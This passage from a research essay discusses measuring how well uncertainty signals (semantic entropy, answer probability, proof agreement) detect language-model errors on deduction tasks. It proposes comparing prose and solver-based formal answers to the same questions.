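| Free text | 40% | almost 0% | almost 1 |

The model's knowledge and the signal are the same in every row, so a two-label deduction benchmark could score 0.12 lower than an open-ended one even if guesses were equally easy to detect in both.

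Dakhmouche and colleagues tested four models on both multiple-choice exam questions and TriviaQA. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probability of the chosen option had an AUROC of 0.81 on the multiple-choice questions, and semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA. For Qwen3 8B, the figures were 0.65 and 0.79. The two sets differ in the knowledge they test as well as in answer format, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of format, even with the same models.

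This evidence includes almost no formal proofs. Ganguly and colleagues studied programs that leave the deduction to a solver, so their results mostly concern translation. Arkoudas and Batzoglou used formal proofs, but they tested stated confidence and models' judgments of single steps, not agreement between sampled proofs. None of these studies measured whether several proofs of the same goal vary more when one of them is wrong.

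### The same questions in both forms

A fair test would give one model the same deduction questions in two forms. In one, it would reason in prose and answer "true", "false" or "unknown". In the other, it would write formulas and a solver would return one of the same three labels. Both forms would use the same number of samples and the same definition of an error. Researchers would then score the signals from each form against the errors in that form's answers.

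Ganguly and colleagues collected both kinds of answer but published the signals' scores only for predicting the solver's errors and disagreement between the two forms. o3-mini on StrategyQA would be a good first comparison because its error rates were nearly equal, at 22% for direct answers and 20% for the solver's. On ProofWriter they were 11% and 6%, so a difference in AUROC might come from the kinds of question the model still got wrong.

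Questions on which only one form fails would be especially useful. If the prose answer is right but the solver's answer is wrong, the question was not too hard for the model, and the mistake is probably in the formulas. A signal that is high for these questions detects something about the formal output, but a signal that is high only when both forms fail may be measuring how hard the question is.

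Another experiment could isolate the effect of the equivalence test without any new samples. A program would convert each sampled formula into a fixed English sentence, so that W → T becomes "every wumpus is a tumpus". A solver would group the formulas by meaning, and a language model would group the sentences the same way. The content would be identical, so any difference in AUROC would come from how accurately each method detects equivalence. The fixed sentences would be easier to compare than ordinary prose, so a second version could have another model paraphrase them first.

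These tests need more questions than most of the existing studies used. If error rates were 20% and AUROC values were near 0.75, the difference in AUROC between the two forms would have a margin of error of about 0.19 with 100 questions and about 0.06 with 1,000.
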